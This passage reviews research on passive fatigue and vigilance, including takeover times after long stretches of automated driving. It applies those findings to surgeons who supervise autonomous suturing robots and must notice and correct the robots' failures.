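### Does attention shrink when demand is low?

Mark Young and Neville Stanton offered a different explanation in *Malleable attentional resources theory* (2002). They proposed that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little. If demand then jumps, as when automation fails, the person has too little capacity to meet a demand they could have managed during normal driving. This could happen within minutes, before fatigue has time to build up.

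To test whether low workload reduces attentional capacity, Young and Stanton had people drive a simulator with different amounts of automation and, whenever they had attention to spare, judge whether pairs of rotated figures matched. With more automation, drivers spent longer looking at the figures for each correct answer, which Young and Stanton took as evidence of reduced capacity. But a driver with nothing else to do has no reason to hurry, so looking time per correct answer would rise even if capacity had not changed.

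*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* recorded the brain's electrical response to sounds while people drove for five or six minutes at a time. The response was weaker when the car was partly automated, which suggests that attention can drop almost at once. This study also leaves open whether the drivers had less attention available or used less of it.

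"Resources" also faces a broader objection as an explanation. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes the term as a metaphor that mixes attention and memory with effort, which makes it hard to define or measure. It also points out that the usual theory of limited resources cannot easily explain why minds wander during undemanding monitoring. Young and Stanton designed their version to cover such cases, but it is circular if the only evidence of a smaller capacity is the poor performance that the smaller capacity is supposed to explain.

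In 2002, Gerald Matthews and Desmond tired drivers in a simulator and found that their steering got worse on straight stretches but not on bends, where the work was harder. This is difficult to reconcile with the theory that capacity shrinks under low workload, because if capacity had shrunk on the straights, steering should also have got worse on the next bend. The drivers seem instead to have relaxed where they thought they could and tried harder where they had to. Capacity might recover within seconds of entering a bend, but then its shrinkage would matter only for the most sudden takeovers.

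### Blood flow to the brain during monitoring

Blood flow in the brain can be used to measure mental activity without relying on self-reports. When part of the brain becomes more active, it produces more carbon dioxide, the vessels supplying it widen, and blood reaches it faster. An ultrasound probe in a headband can track blood speed in a main artery on each side of the head throughout a session.

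Schnittger, Johannes and colleagues, in *Relation of cerebral blood flow velocity and level of vigilance in humans*, found that detections and blood flow fell together over 30 minutes of watching for rare targets. They had no comparison group, so general drowsiness could have caused both declines. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009), in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, review experiments that included one. Some participants looked at the same display for 30 or 40 minutes with nothing to detect, and their blood flow stayed level. Blood flow declined only in people who had a task, and their detections declined with it.

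In one of these experiments, people watched a simulated air-traffic display for planes on a collision course. Some heard a recorded voice say "look" shortly before each one appeared. People whose warnings were always right maintained steady detection for the full 40 minutes. When the planes were faint, this group also had the highest blood flow on the right side of the brain at the end, and people who had no warning had the lowest. Matthews, in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, similarly reports that blood flow and performance declined together during a 36-minute simulated drive.

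Warm and colleagues interpret the falling blood flow as mental resources running down, but flow would also fall in someone who was gradually trying less. The comparison with people who had no task rules out simple drowsiness. It cannot decide between these two explanations, because people with no task had no effort to withdraw. In a 12-minute version of the task, detections fell while blood flow stayed level, so a surgeon could become less attentive during a row of stitches without any change that the ultrasound would detect.

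### How watching can be both uneventful and hard work

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that keeping watch is mentally demanding. This is almost the reverse of the explanations above, which start from a task that demands too little. Some of their evidence comes from the experiment by Grier and colleagues, in which 64 students inspected pictures of electronic parts for 50 minutes. A picture appeared every three seconds, for a fifth of a second. The students who rated the workload put it near the top of the scale, far above the ratings from people who sorted playing cards. Those who answered questions about their mood finished more distressed than the norm, as in active fatigue, and less engaged, as in passive fatigue.

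Half of the students pressed a key for each damaged part, and the other half pressed it for each good part, which meant about 19 presses a minute. Both groups found the work equally demanding and became similarly disengaged. Frequent action does not keep people engaged if it is routine, so a surgeon who had to press a button to approve every sound stitch might be no more engaged than one who pressed it only for faulty stitches.

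Differences between the tasks explain part of the contradiction. The students had to judge twenty briefly shown pictures a minute, whereas the drivers in Saxby's automated car had to watch two diamonds and reported the lowest workload of the three groups. Watching a robot suture is much more like sitting in the automated car than judging the pictures.

Watching a dull task is tiring and stressful for someone who keeps bringing their attention back to it, but may be easy for someone who stops doing so. Two surgeons could supervise the same row of stitches and one find it tiring and the other restful, and the one who found it restful may have been less attentive.

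Experiments can distinguish between the two explanations by making the task harder for people who are already tired. If their resources have run down, they should do worse, but if they have reduced their effort because the task demanded little, they should improve. The drivers' good steering on bends supports the second explanation, at least for undemanding tasks.

Offering a reward is another way to test whether attention declines because people use up a limited supply or because they lose interest. Money should help if they have lost interest, but a depleted supply would need rest to recover. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that a reward can weaken the decline, which favours loss of interest as the cause. Attention still declined, though, so depletion may also contribute.

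In a comparable surgical test, surgeons would watch a robot sew for half an hour, and then some of them would also assess the tension and spacing of each stitch. If those surgeons caught more faults than the rest, underload would be the more likely cause.

### Operators of remotely piloted aircraft

People who supervise several drones at once are in some ways closer to the surgeon's situation than drivers are, because their software does most of the job and only occasionally needs help. In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, 131 people carried out a simulated two-hour mission with an automated aid that recommended decisions. Their engagement and performance declined, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of passive fatigue. *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (Wohleber, Matthews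 and colleagues, 2018) reports that accuracy fell on the more demanding of two surveillance tasks, especially when the aid was unreliable.

According to Matthews, tired operators followed the automation's recommendations less and less on the difficult task, although the aid was useful there. Matthews suggests that they may have been trying to reduce their workload, since consulting the aid takes some effort. A surgeon with passive fatigue might likewise stop checking the on-screen confidence estimate for the robot's next stitch when that estimate would be most useful.

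*Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* describes a four-hour simulation in which the software needed input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The 10-minute schedule required input about as often as STITCH 2.0 did. Participants were distracted for almost half the time and became less able to sustain attention, yet their reaction times to system-generated events tended to get shorter, perhaps through practice. One of the best performers was distracted for about a third of the session but regularly switched back to the task. Brief distraction may therefore be tolerable when the machine signals that it needs input, but a distracted surgeon could miss a failure that triggers no alert.

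### What this suggests about watching a robot suture

Applying these findings to surgeons requires inference, but several features of the job should bring on passive fatigue. The surgeon rarely acts, and the robot repeats the same slow sequence. At a console, the surgeon sits still with their face in a viewer, a few steps from the rest of the team. A single row of stitches takes as long as the shortest drives in which drivers of automated cars lost engagement.

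The stakes of surgery should help surgeons stay engaged. A student who hits a simulated van harms nobody, and the experiment with money suggests that people watch better when they have something to gain. Expertise could help or hurt. An experienced surgeon sees more in living tissue than a student sees in a simulated roadside, and livelier scenery delayed the loss of engagement. But the surgeon may find simple closure unchallenging, and long experience did not stop the 747 pilots' minds from wandering.

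Talking with colleagues in the room may relieve a surgeon's tiredness without improving readiness. In the 2023 driving experiment, a phone conversation or a quiz made drivers feel less tired but did not make them brake sooner. The pilots missed more callouts while talking.

Short autonomous phases are probably the best protection, because the surgeon resumes active work before becoming very disengaged. It is unclear how much activity restores engagement, since drivers were still slow to brake after two minutes of driving again. A surgeon may also have active fatigue before the watching begins, and none of these experiments tested people who did.

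## What driving experiments show about takeover after long automated stretches

Psychologists have tested how well drivers take back control after an automated car has driven them for an hour or more. Drivers with nothing else to do usually become sleepy, often within 20 to 40 minutes. Some experiments found slower or rougher takeovers after a long automated stretch, but others found no difference.

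### Partial and conditional automation

A car with partial automation (level 2 on the industry's scale) steers and keeps its distance, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and correct any mistake, even without a warning. With conditional automation (level 3), the car monitors the road. The driver may read or watch a film, and has to take over only when the car signals.

A surgeon supervising a robot as it places a row of stitches has much the same job as the driver of a partially automated car, because both must keep watching and some failures trigger no alarm. Most experiments on takeover after a long automated stretch have instead used conditional automation, where the driver doesn't have to keep watching. The experiments in which drivers had nothing to do but look at the road come closest to surgery, although the researchers usually told them that the car would alert them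 when they had to take over.

Having to keep watch may slow the onset of sleepiness. In 2023, researchers in Germany recorded the brain activity of 23 adults on a test track. The participants were sleepier and had a lower mental workload with conditional automation than with partial automation or manual driving. Experiments with conditional automation may therefore overstate how sleepy a supervising surgeon would become.

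A driver can be awake without paying attention. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* distinguishes the almost immediate drop in attention under partial automation from mental fatigue, which builds up slowly over a long drive whether or not the car is automated. On a real motorway, nine drivers of a partially automated Tesla reported a low workload, and both their workload and heart rate fell over time. The researchers thought the drivers were getting used to the car and the experiment, which would be harmless, but the same readings could come from drivers who were slowly disengaging.

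### Normal takeover times

In the Delft University of Technology thesis *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) distinguishes between takeover time, counted from the car's request, and the time budget, how long the car allows for the takeover. Many experiments have used a budget of seven seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives its customers ten.

In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues collected 520 takeover times from 129 studies. The average was 2.72 seconds and the range was 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of the field. Most times were short, but a few were very long. The review found no agreement on a takeover time that would suit every situation.

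Urgency accounts for some of this spread. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A driver who takes 25 seconds on an empty road could probably take over faster in an emergency and may have used the time to look around, so a slow takeover is not always a bad one. Designing for the average is still risky, because a time budget that suits most drivers can be too short for the slowest.

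People whose job is to monitor automation can take over very quickly. In field tests of automated cars in California, four manufacturers recorded 1,143 takeovers. Drivers took 1.14 seconds on average, with manufacturer averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These test drivers resemble supervising surgeons more than most experimental participants do, because they were trained and had to watch the road throughout. But averages that pool all the takeovers cannot show whether a driver was slower at the end of a shift than at the beginning.

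### Sleepiness during the drive

Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, compared automated with manual driving among 60 people aged 18 to 87. Half had slept normally. The other half had slept less than five hours on average and came to the simulator in the evening. In each group, 15 people drove manually and 15 sat in a conditionally automated car with no phone or other activity.

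Trained observers watched each driver's face on camera for one minute in every five. They counted yawns, long blinks and similar signs, and rated tiredness from 0 (alert) to 8 (nodding off). A rating of 3 meant moderate tiredness, with the eyes closing for half a second or more at a time. An earlier conference paper on the experiment, *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, gives the average ratings.

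| Group | 5 min | 15 min | 20 min | 35 min | 55 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, short of sleep | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | – | – |
| Automated, rested | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Manual, short of sleep | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | – |
| Manual, rested | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The researchers triggered the takeover once a driver became moderately tired, and that driver's ratings ended there. A dash marks a time by which this had happened to at least half of the group. After 20 minutes, rested drivers in the automated car already looked more tired than people who were short of sleep but driving by hand.

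The ratings may exaggerate the difference a little, because resting the head on a hand and rubbing the face counted as signs of tiredness, and both are easier for someone who isn't holding a steering wheel. But having free hands cannot explain why several drivers in the automated car closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

The German insurers' accident research institute (UDV) took part in the study. Its *Tiredness and level 3* advises that drivers with nothing else to do should spend no more than 15 minutes in conditionally automated driving. It chose this limit because tiredness ratings rose significantly between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. At 15 minutes, however, the rested drivers were only slightly tired on average, and the researchers did not test takeovers until about an hour into the drive. The limit is therefore a precaution against sleepiness, and the experiment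 did not show that takeovers get worse at 15 minutes.

In the newest experiment, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026, *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*) had people sit through 50 minutes of automated driving in a simulator with no other task. The participants were more fatigued than when they drove manually or did a memory exercise in the automated car. Four in five showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Their heart rate fell and they blinked more often.

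Coyne (2025), in *Merging psychology and technology*, a thesis from the University of Galway, describes fatigue during a long automated drive as a series of peaks with brief recoveries between them, not a steady increase. If an experimenter tests every driver at the same minute, some will therefore be at their sleepiest and others will have just recovered.

### Takeovers by tired drivers

*It's Out of Our Hands Now!* (Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, 2017) tested whether passive fatigue harms a takeover by comparing a dull activity with a lively one over drives of the same length. In a simulator, 56 employees of the carmaker BMW each took two 25-minute automated rides. On one ride they answered quiz questions on a tablet. On the other they watched the tablet for the letter "p" among similar letters, with a new letter only every 10 to 15 seconds. At the end of each ride, the driver had to deal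 with an accident in the lane ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

Watching for letters made drivers sleepier, as measured by their own reports and how much of the time their eyes were closed, but it had no clear effect on their takeovers. When there was an accident ahead, drivers responded in 2.65 seconds on average after watching for letters and 3.14 seconds after the quiz. In the bend, they took 2.47 seconds after watching for letters and 2.31 seconds after the quiz. Neither difference was statistically reliable, and braking, steering and lane keeping were also about the same. There was one collision after each activity.

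Jarosch and two colleagues then doubled the ride to 50 minutes, with 73 participants who each did only one of the activities. This time, those who did the monotonous monitoring task took over less well than those who did the quiz. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) compares the 25-minute and 50-minute results and describes a decline in takeover quality, with more collisions or loss of control after the longer ride.

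Both experiments compared the monotonous condition only with the quiz. The difference at 50 minutes could therefore mean that monotony harms a takeover, that a quiz helps one, or both. Drivers in the monotonous condition were also watching a tablet, whereas a supervising surgeon watches the work itself and already has some idea of what is going wrong when an alarm sounds.

In the experiment by Vogelpohl and colleagues, drivers received a request to take over in heavy rain. Five seconds later, the car in front braked hard, from 120 to 80 kilometres an hour. Sleep-deprived drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for rested drivers after a long drive. About 30% of the sleep-deprived drivers accounted for most of the delay, and the others were about as quick as the rested group. According to UDV, it took six to seven seconds for 90% of the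 drivers to switch off the automation, more than twice the average.

After taking over, drivers coped with the braking car about as well as those who had driven by hand throughout, though they were more likely to stay behind it than to overtake, which may have been sensible in heavy rain. On average, they looked at the speedometer nearly two seconds later than the manual drivers. UDV treats checking the speedometer and mirror as a sign that the driver understands the situation, and concludes that tired drivers need 12 to 15 seconds' warning. But a glance at the speedometer is a doubtful measure of situation awareness, because even the manual drivers, who had been controlling the car all along, took about ten seconds to look at it.

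Fatigue can also affect steering without delaying the takeover. Khan (2025), in the Trinity College Dublin thesis *Driver Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, reports that fatigued drivers responded to the takeover request as quickly as others but then steered less steadily. Playing a game beforehand disrupted lane keeping more than fatigue did. Saxby's drivers, by contrast, steered steadily but braked late, though they had been driving manually again for more than two minutes before the van pulled out.

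A Munich experiment found that fatigue had no effect on the takeover. Participants spent an hour in a simulated conditionally automated car. The researchers encouraged some to become tired and others to stay alert with activities of their choice. A quarter of the first group temporarily showed strong signs of fatigue or fell asleep, mostly between the twentieth and fortieth minutes. When the takeover came at the end of the hour, the first group managed it as well as the alert group, but some of the tired participants had probably recovered by then. Both groups had also spent an hour in the car, so the comparison could not reveal any harm the hour did to everyone.

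Researchers can watch for sleepiness and trigger the takeover when they see it, so that they don't test people who have already recovered. Kreuzmair, Gold and Meyer did this in *The Influence of Driver Fatigue on Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles* with 22 drivers who had slept for about four hours and started at six in the morning. The drivers sat in an automated car on a simulated night-time motorway for up to two and a half hours, and the car requested a takeover each time a driver reached a new level of sleepiness.

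In the harder of two scenarios, drivers had to change lanes around moving roadworks while another car approached. Takeovers took an average of 2.97 seconds when drivers were alert, 1.75 seconds when they were very sleepy, and 3.17 seconds when they were starting to fall asleep. Practice probably explains the drop, since the sleepier takeovers came later. The rise is uncertain because the whole experiment included only six takeovers by people falling asleep. Measures of takeover quality, such as how sharply drivers braked or swerved, did not differ reliably between levels of sleepiness. The car also began braking by itself at the takeover request and would have stopped in time, so a slow response carried little risk.

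Together, these experiments suggest that most people who are tired but awake can still respond promptly to an alarm. A minority respond more slowly when sleepy, and driving after the takeover is sometimes worse, most clearly when it follows 50 minutes of monotony.

### Longer and shorter drives

Other researchers have varied the length of the automated stretch while keeping the driver's activity the same. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2019) had 30 people watch a film of their choice in a moving simulator. The car drove itself for 10 minutes, then an hour, then another 10 minutes, and participants took over at the end of each stretch.

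After the hour of automated driving, drivers were drowsier, reacted about half a second later and swerved more sharply to avoid the obstacle. A car at 120 kilometres an hour travels 17 metres in half a second. Practice cannot explain the result, because it should have made the second takeover better than the first. Bourrelly and colleagues recommend several short automated periods instead of one long one.

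Pipkorn and colleagues tested seventeen Volvo employees in a real car on a test track. The participants played a game on a tablet while the car seemed to drive itself, although a person in the back seat was steering. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, the car signaled them to take over, and five to seven seconds later the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a lane marked with traffic cones.

Drivers took 2.91 seconds on average to resume control after the shorter stretch and 3.53 seconds after the longer one. Much of the difference came from four people who, after the longer stretch, did not hold down the two steering-wheel buttons long enough and had to try again. Without them, the average after the longer stretch was 3.12 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues blame unfamiliar controls more than fatigue. Three of the four had the longer stretch second, so more time had passed since they practised. How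 well people drove through the cones did not differ credibly between the two durations, and nobody crashed.

Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study that compared takeovers after about five and about 20 minutes of automated driving. Drivers took over only a tenth of a second later after the longer drive, and no less well. The clear losses of quality have come from drives of 50 minutes or an hour. Pipkorn and colleagues think this difference in length may explain why the studies disagree. It seems a better explanation than the urgency of the takeover, since experiments that gave drivers similar amounts of time to respond had different results. Still, four studies with different activities and hazards are too few to establish how long a drive must be before takeovers get worse.

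### Limits of the experiments

Most of these results come from simulators, where a collision hurts nobody and drivers may let themselves doze more readily. The effects were milder in a real car on the test track. Drivers started steering around the cones slightly earlier after automation than after driving by hand, although they then drove a little faster. Unlike in most simulator studies, however, the takeover request came several seconds before the hazard appeared, and the drivers had already practised the route through the cones. Pipkorn and colleagues could not tell whether the real car or the early warning explained the milder effects.

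The participants were also new to supervising automation. Vogelpohl and colleagues gave theirs a training drive of about 12 minutes, and Jarosch and colleagues gave theirs 10. More practice would probably shorten takeover times, as it seems to have done for the drivers who faced roadworks repeatedly. It might have less effect on sleepiness, and experience could even make people more relaxed about a system they have never seen fail.

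Researchers must also choose how many takeovers each person faces. With a single takeover, as in the 50-minute and 60-minute comparisons, practice doesn't distort the result, but researchers can't tell a naturally slow driver from a tired one. Several takeovers let them compare each driver's own responses, but the driver learns what is coming and may stay more alert while waiting for it than a real driver, who might go for months without a request.

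A longer drive changes more than the driver's fatigue. After an hour, a driver may also be absorbed in a film, trust the car more, or have forgotten which button to press. When a longer drive leads to a slower takeover, any of these changes could be the cause. The comparisons between dull and lively activities avoid this problem by keeping the length of the drive constant. In those comparisons, an effect appeared at 50 minutes but not at 25 or 60.

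Nearly every experiment also assumed that the car would give a clear warning in good time. Real cars do not always do so. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 report on road-vehicle tests, describes two cars that drifted out of their lanes when they reached the limits of their abilities. They issued takeover requests 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Even an alert driver would usually need longer than that to respond, so the driver would have to notice the drift before the warning.

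An alarm can wake a sleepy driver and turn their attention to the road, which may be why so many of the tired drivers responded well. The drivers in Greenlee's study had no alarm, and they missed more hazards as the drive went on.

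## What taking over an autonomous surgical phase requires

When a suturing robot has a problem, the surgeon has to notice it, stop the robot, work out where the needle, thread, tissue and instruments are, align the hand controls with the instruments, and then correct the fault. Passive fatigue should most impair noticing the problem and working out the state of the wound. I infer this from studies of drivers and of people doing monitoring tasks in laboratories, because researchers have not yet timed takeovers by surgeons who had been watching a robot for a long time. The closest experiments used a surgical console for a driving task or asked non-surgeons to judge surgical images.

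### From noticing the fault to correcting it

If the thread loops over a gripper while the robot sews, the surgeon has to be looking at the right part of the image to notice in time. Even an alert watcher tends to look there later than someone doing the work. In *Saccadic delays on targets while watching videos*, Atkins, Jiang and colleagues (2012) had 17 people move a peg between dishes with a keyhole instrument, then watch videos of the task at least two weeks later. Their eyes moved to each new target about 0.6 seconds later when watching than when doing the task, probably because a watcher follows the tool while a doer looks ahead to plan the next movement. The watchers had nothing to stop and no patient to protect, so a supervising surgeon may do better. But a surgeon who only follows the gripper will see the loop after it has formed. Passive fatigue would add lapses of attention to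 this delay.

Deciding to stop a robot can take much longer than pressing the stop button. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a mobile robot that explored by itself. When the robot got stuck against a wall, one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, whereas experts gave it more time. A surgeon supervising a suturing robot that corrects itself has the same reason to wait. A surgeon with passive fatigue also has a worse reason, which is that waiting takes no effort.

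Once the robot has stopped, the surgeon needs to know which stitches are tight, which gripper holds the needle, where the thread runs and whether anything is pulling on the tissue. According to Hari and colleagues, when STITCH 2.0 failed, the supervisor might have to realign the needle, replace a dropped one, untangle the thread or free it from a gripper. Each fault requires a different first step, and a surgeon who pulls on a thread without seeing that it is caught could tear the tissue. The robot's estimate of the needle's position would help, but it was wrong by up to 5 millimetres when the needle pointed away from the camera.

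The console can make taking over harder. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes how surgeons immersed in the viewer block out the rest of the room and cannot clearly see the patient, the table, the robot's arms or the team. A surgeon whose mind has wandered has also missed some of what happened, and it may not be visible in the current image, since a stitch that slackened two minutes ago may now lie under a fold of tissue.

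Taking over also involves a more mechanical task, lining up the controls. At a da Vinci console, the surgeon moves a pair of handles and the instruments copy the movement. During an autonomous phase, the instruments may move without the handles, leaving the two pointing in different directions. The surgeon has to realign them and match the grip, because a gripper may otherwise open and drop the needle. Motors in the handles can do much of this, and passive fatigue should matter little unless it leads the surgeon to rush.

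In open surgery, the surgeon's hands may be full when the robot needs correcting. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) describes a small trial in which a robot managed the thread while a surgeon sewed rows of five stitches in a model wound. In two failed rounds, the robot's approach was so far off that the surgeon had to let go of the needle driver or forceps to correct it.

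The last step is ordinary surgical handwork, which passive fatigue should affect least, judging by how steadily Saxby's drivers steered.

### The safety margin

The steps can be set against the time available:

safety margin = time until harm − (time to notice + time to stop + time to work out the state + time to align the controls + time to correct)

The available time starts when the fault first becomes visible. If the margin is positive, the surgeon finishes before that time runs out. If stopping the robot removes the danger, only the time taken to notice the fault and stop the robot counts against the margin, because the surgeon can do the rest without hurrying.

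In a hypothetical case, the robot leaves the second stitch of a row loose. The four remaining stitches take 100 seconds each, so the surgeon has 400 seconds before the robot finishes the row and ties the thread. A surgeon who notices within 10 seconds can take up the slack immediately, but one who notices after 150 seconds needs longer to understand what has happened and must also work the slack through a later stitch.

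In the other case, the tip of an instrument is 8 millimetres from a blood vessel and moving towards it at 4 millimetres a second, so the surgeon has two seconds to stop it. An alert surgeon notices after 0.8 seconds and takes 0.4 seconds to decide and press the stop. A less alert surgeon takes a second longer to notice.

| Seconds | Loose stitch, noticed early | Loose stitch, noticed late | Vessel, alert surgeon | Vessel, slower surgeon |
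|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until harm | 400 | 400 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Notice | 10 | 150 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Work out the state | 20 | 40 | After the halt | After the halt |
| Align the controls | 5 | 5 | After the halt | After the halt |
| Correct | 60 | 150 | After the halt | After the halt |
| Safety margin | 304 | 54 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

A surgeon who misses the loose stitch for two and a half minutes still has almost a minute to spare. The lapse causes extra work and perhaps a few more needle holes. Near the vessel, reacting one second later means the instrument cuts it instead of stopping 3.2 millimetres short.

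A delay as small as the one in Saxby's braking test would not use up the margin near the vessel, but a lapse of a second or two would. A surgeon's average response time is therefore a poor measure of safety there.

If the tip nicks the vessel, stopping the robot no longer removes the danger. Every step in the formula counts again, because the vessel bleeds while the surgeon works out where the instruments are, lines up the handles and reaches for the bleeding point. The blood also hides the view the surgeon needs for these steps.

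### How far the comparison with driving holds

A surgical robot can usually stop and hold still, which is its largest difference from a car. A car at motorway speed travels a long way while braking, and stopping in a lane creates a new hazard. The kidney robot's tool barely moves before its controlled stop begins. Once the instruments are still, a surgeon can often take 20 seconds to understand the scene if needed. In that case, takeover times as long as those in some driving experiments would do the patient little harm.

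Holding still is not always safe, however. The patient's breathing and heartbeat keep moving the tissue, so a gripper that stops moving while holding it may start to pull on it. A hot instrument resting against tissue keeps heating it after the arm stops. Withdrawing the instrument does not always solve the problem either. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026), a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels could withdraw the wire when its software predicted a failure, but the trials did not establish that withdrawing was safe or beneficial.

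Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, contrast a missed turn, which a driver can correct, with a surgical error, which may be permanent. Collisions can also cause permanent harm, but a driver knows about a collision at once, whereas lasting harm in surgery can go unseen at the time, as when the robot cuts into a hidden tumour.

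A driver who looks up sees most of what matters, including the road, the other cars and the lane, but a surgeon needs to know what the robot has already done. In gallbladder removal, a clip in view could be the first of three or the last, and whether it is safe to cut depends on which. In *AR-Supported Supervision of Conditional Autonomous Robots*, Schreiter, Schott and colleagues (2022) worked out what information a surgeon and a spine-drilling robot would have to exchange, and built an augmented-reality display for it. A record of completed steps on such a display could help the surgeon work out more quickly what the robot has done, though it would be only as reliable as the software that kept it.

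The steering wheel also stays connected to the road wheels in most cars, so a driver has nothing to realign. But surgeons have colleagues in the room who can spot a fault, while many drivers are alone.

Higher stakes probably make both drivers and surgeons supervise automation more closely. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports that drivers in a simulator monitored the automation more, and took over more often, when the drive was riskier. Their trust dropped after a failure, then fully recovered. A surgeon may likewise watch closely after a fault and relax again after several rows without one.

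Driving experiments therefore apply best to surgical emergencies in which stopping does not help, and to the seconds before the surgeon presses the stop button. They apply less well to the recovery afterwards, which may take a surgeon longer than a driver but is usually less urgent.

### Silent and flagged failures

An alarm shortens the time a supervisor takes to notice a failure. Without one, the supervisor has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives this burden as a reason for having the robot ask for help when its software is uncertain. Passive fatigue should therefore do the most harm when a failure triggers no alarm. People who work with very reliable systems also come to underestimate the chance of an error, as *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and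 the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* points out.

When the system flags a failure, the effects of fatigue should appear after the alarm, as the surgeon tries to make sense of the image. The alarm rouses the surgeon but doesn't show what they missed in the previous few minutes. For example, it may indicate that the needle grasp failed but not that the thread has also slipped. The surgeon could therefore respond within a second and still make the wrong correction.

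Reliable warnings are also hard to produce. In simulation, the software for the blood-vessel robot detected at least 99.3% of failures, typically 20 to 27 control steps ahead. In a physical model, the predicted risk still rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs and often passed the 50% level that triggered a warning on the screen. A surgeon who gets frequent false warnings has more to do, which might hold off boredom, but also learns that most warnings are false. When a true warning appears, the surgeon still has to judge from the image whether anything is wrong, much as in a silent failure.

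### Taking over a simulated car from a da Vinci console

Two experiments have measured takeovers at a da Vinci console, but the task in both was driving. In the earlier one, *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020), Nagy, Drexler and colleagues attached 3D-printed pieces of a steering wheel to the console's handles and used its pedals as an accelerator and brake. Seven people each went through eight scenarios. The simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participant typed a text message with their head outside the viewer. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who either stepped into the road or stayed on the pavement. Some scenarios added an oncoming car or heavy rain.

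The car switched to manual control as the alarm sounded, so it had begun to drift out of its lane by the time the participant looked into the viewer. A surgical robot would normally hold still at that point. Each participant's average takeover time, measured to the first large movement of the wheel or brake, was between about 1.6 and 3.2 seconds. Takeover time fell slightly over the eight scenarios, but seven participants are too few to say much about that.

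In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 15 licensed drivers in four clear-weather scenarios. Takeover took an average of 2.82 seconds in runs that ended in a collision, mostly with the kerb, and 2.70 seconds in the others. The difference was not reliable. When the pedestrian did step out, a typical driver would have first moved the controls with about a quarter of a second left.

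After each run the drivers answered questions about the scene, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. They averaged 3.87 points after runs without a collision and 2.79 after runs with one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In each of the last two scenarios, drivers with lower scores collided more (correlations of −0.60 and −0.55). Practice improved the scores but not the takeover times. Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation matters more in a takeover than reacting fast.

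The idea suits surgery, but this evidence for it is weak. The drivers answered the questions after the event, so a collision could have impaired their memory of the scene. Some questions, such as the colour of the pedestrian's trousers, had little to do with avoiding a collision. All the drivers went through the scenarios in the same order, which makes it hard to separate the effects of practice from the difficulty of each scenario.

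The two experiments suggest that a person takes roughly two or three seconds after an alarm to look into the viewer, take hold of the handles and make a first movement, when there are no surgical instruments to line up. They don't provide direct evidence about passive fatigue, because the automation lasted less than a minute, which is too short to produce much of it, and the participants were texting instead of watching.

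### Experiments with surgical tasks

*Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) reports that surgeons felt uneasy in a passive role while PROBOT, an early surgical robot, removed prostate tissue, and that they wanted a more active part in the operation. With ACROBOT, a bone-cutting robot whose development began the year PROBOT was first used, the surgeon moved the tool and the robot kept it inside a safe region. Unease is weak evidence of how ready a surgeon is to take over, and an uneasy surgeon may well watch more carefully than a comfortable one.

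More recent trials have mostly tested whether robots make surgeons' work easier. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of autonomous surgical assistants, lists outcomes such as workload, completion time, confidence and ease of use. Researchers have studied situation awareness with surgical drills that stop themselves near a nerve, but the surgeon keeps drilling and so is not a passive watcher.

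The closest test of whether people catch a silent surgical failure comes from Johns Hopkins University. Before a robot can guide a needle into the spine, software has to align an X-ray taken during the operation with an earlier three-dimensional scan. If the alignment is wrong, the robot will aim at the wrong place without warning. In *Feeling the Stakes*, Cho, Wu and colleagues asked volunteers from a university to accept or reject such alignments in an office or in a mock operating room, where a robot arm moved a needle towards a model patient whenever the volunteer accepted.

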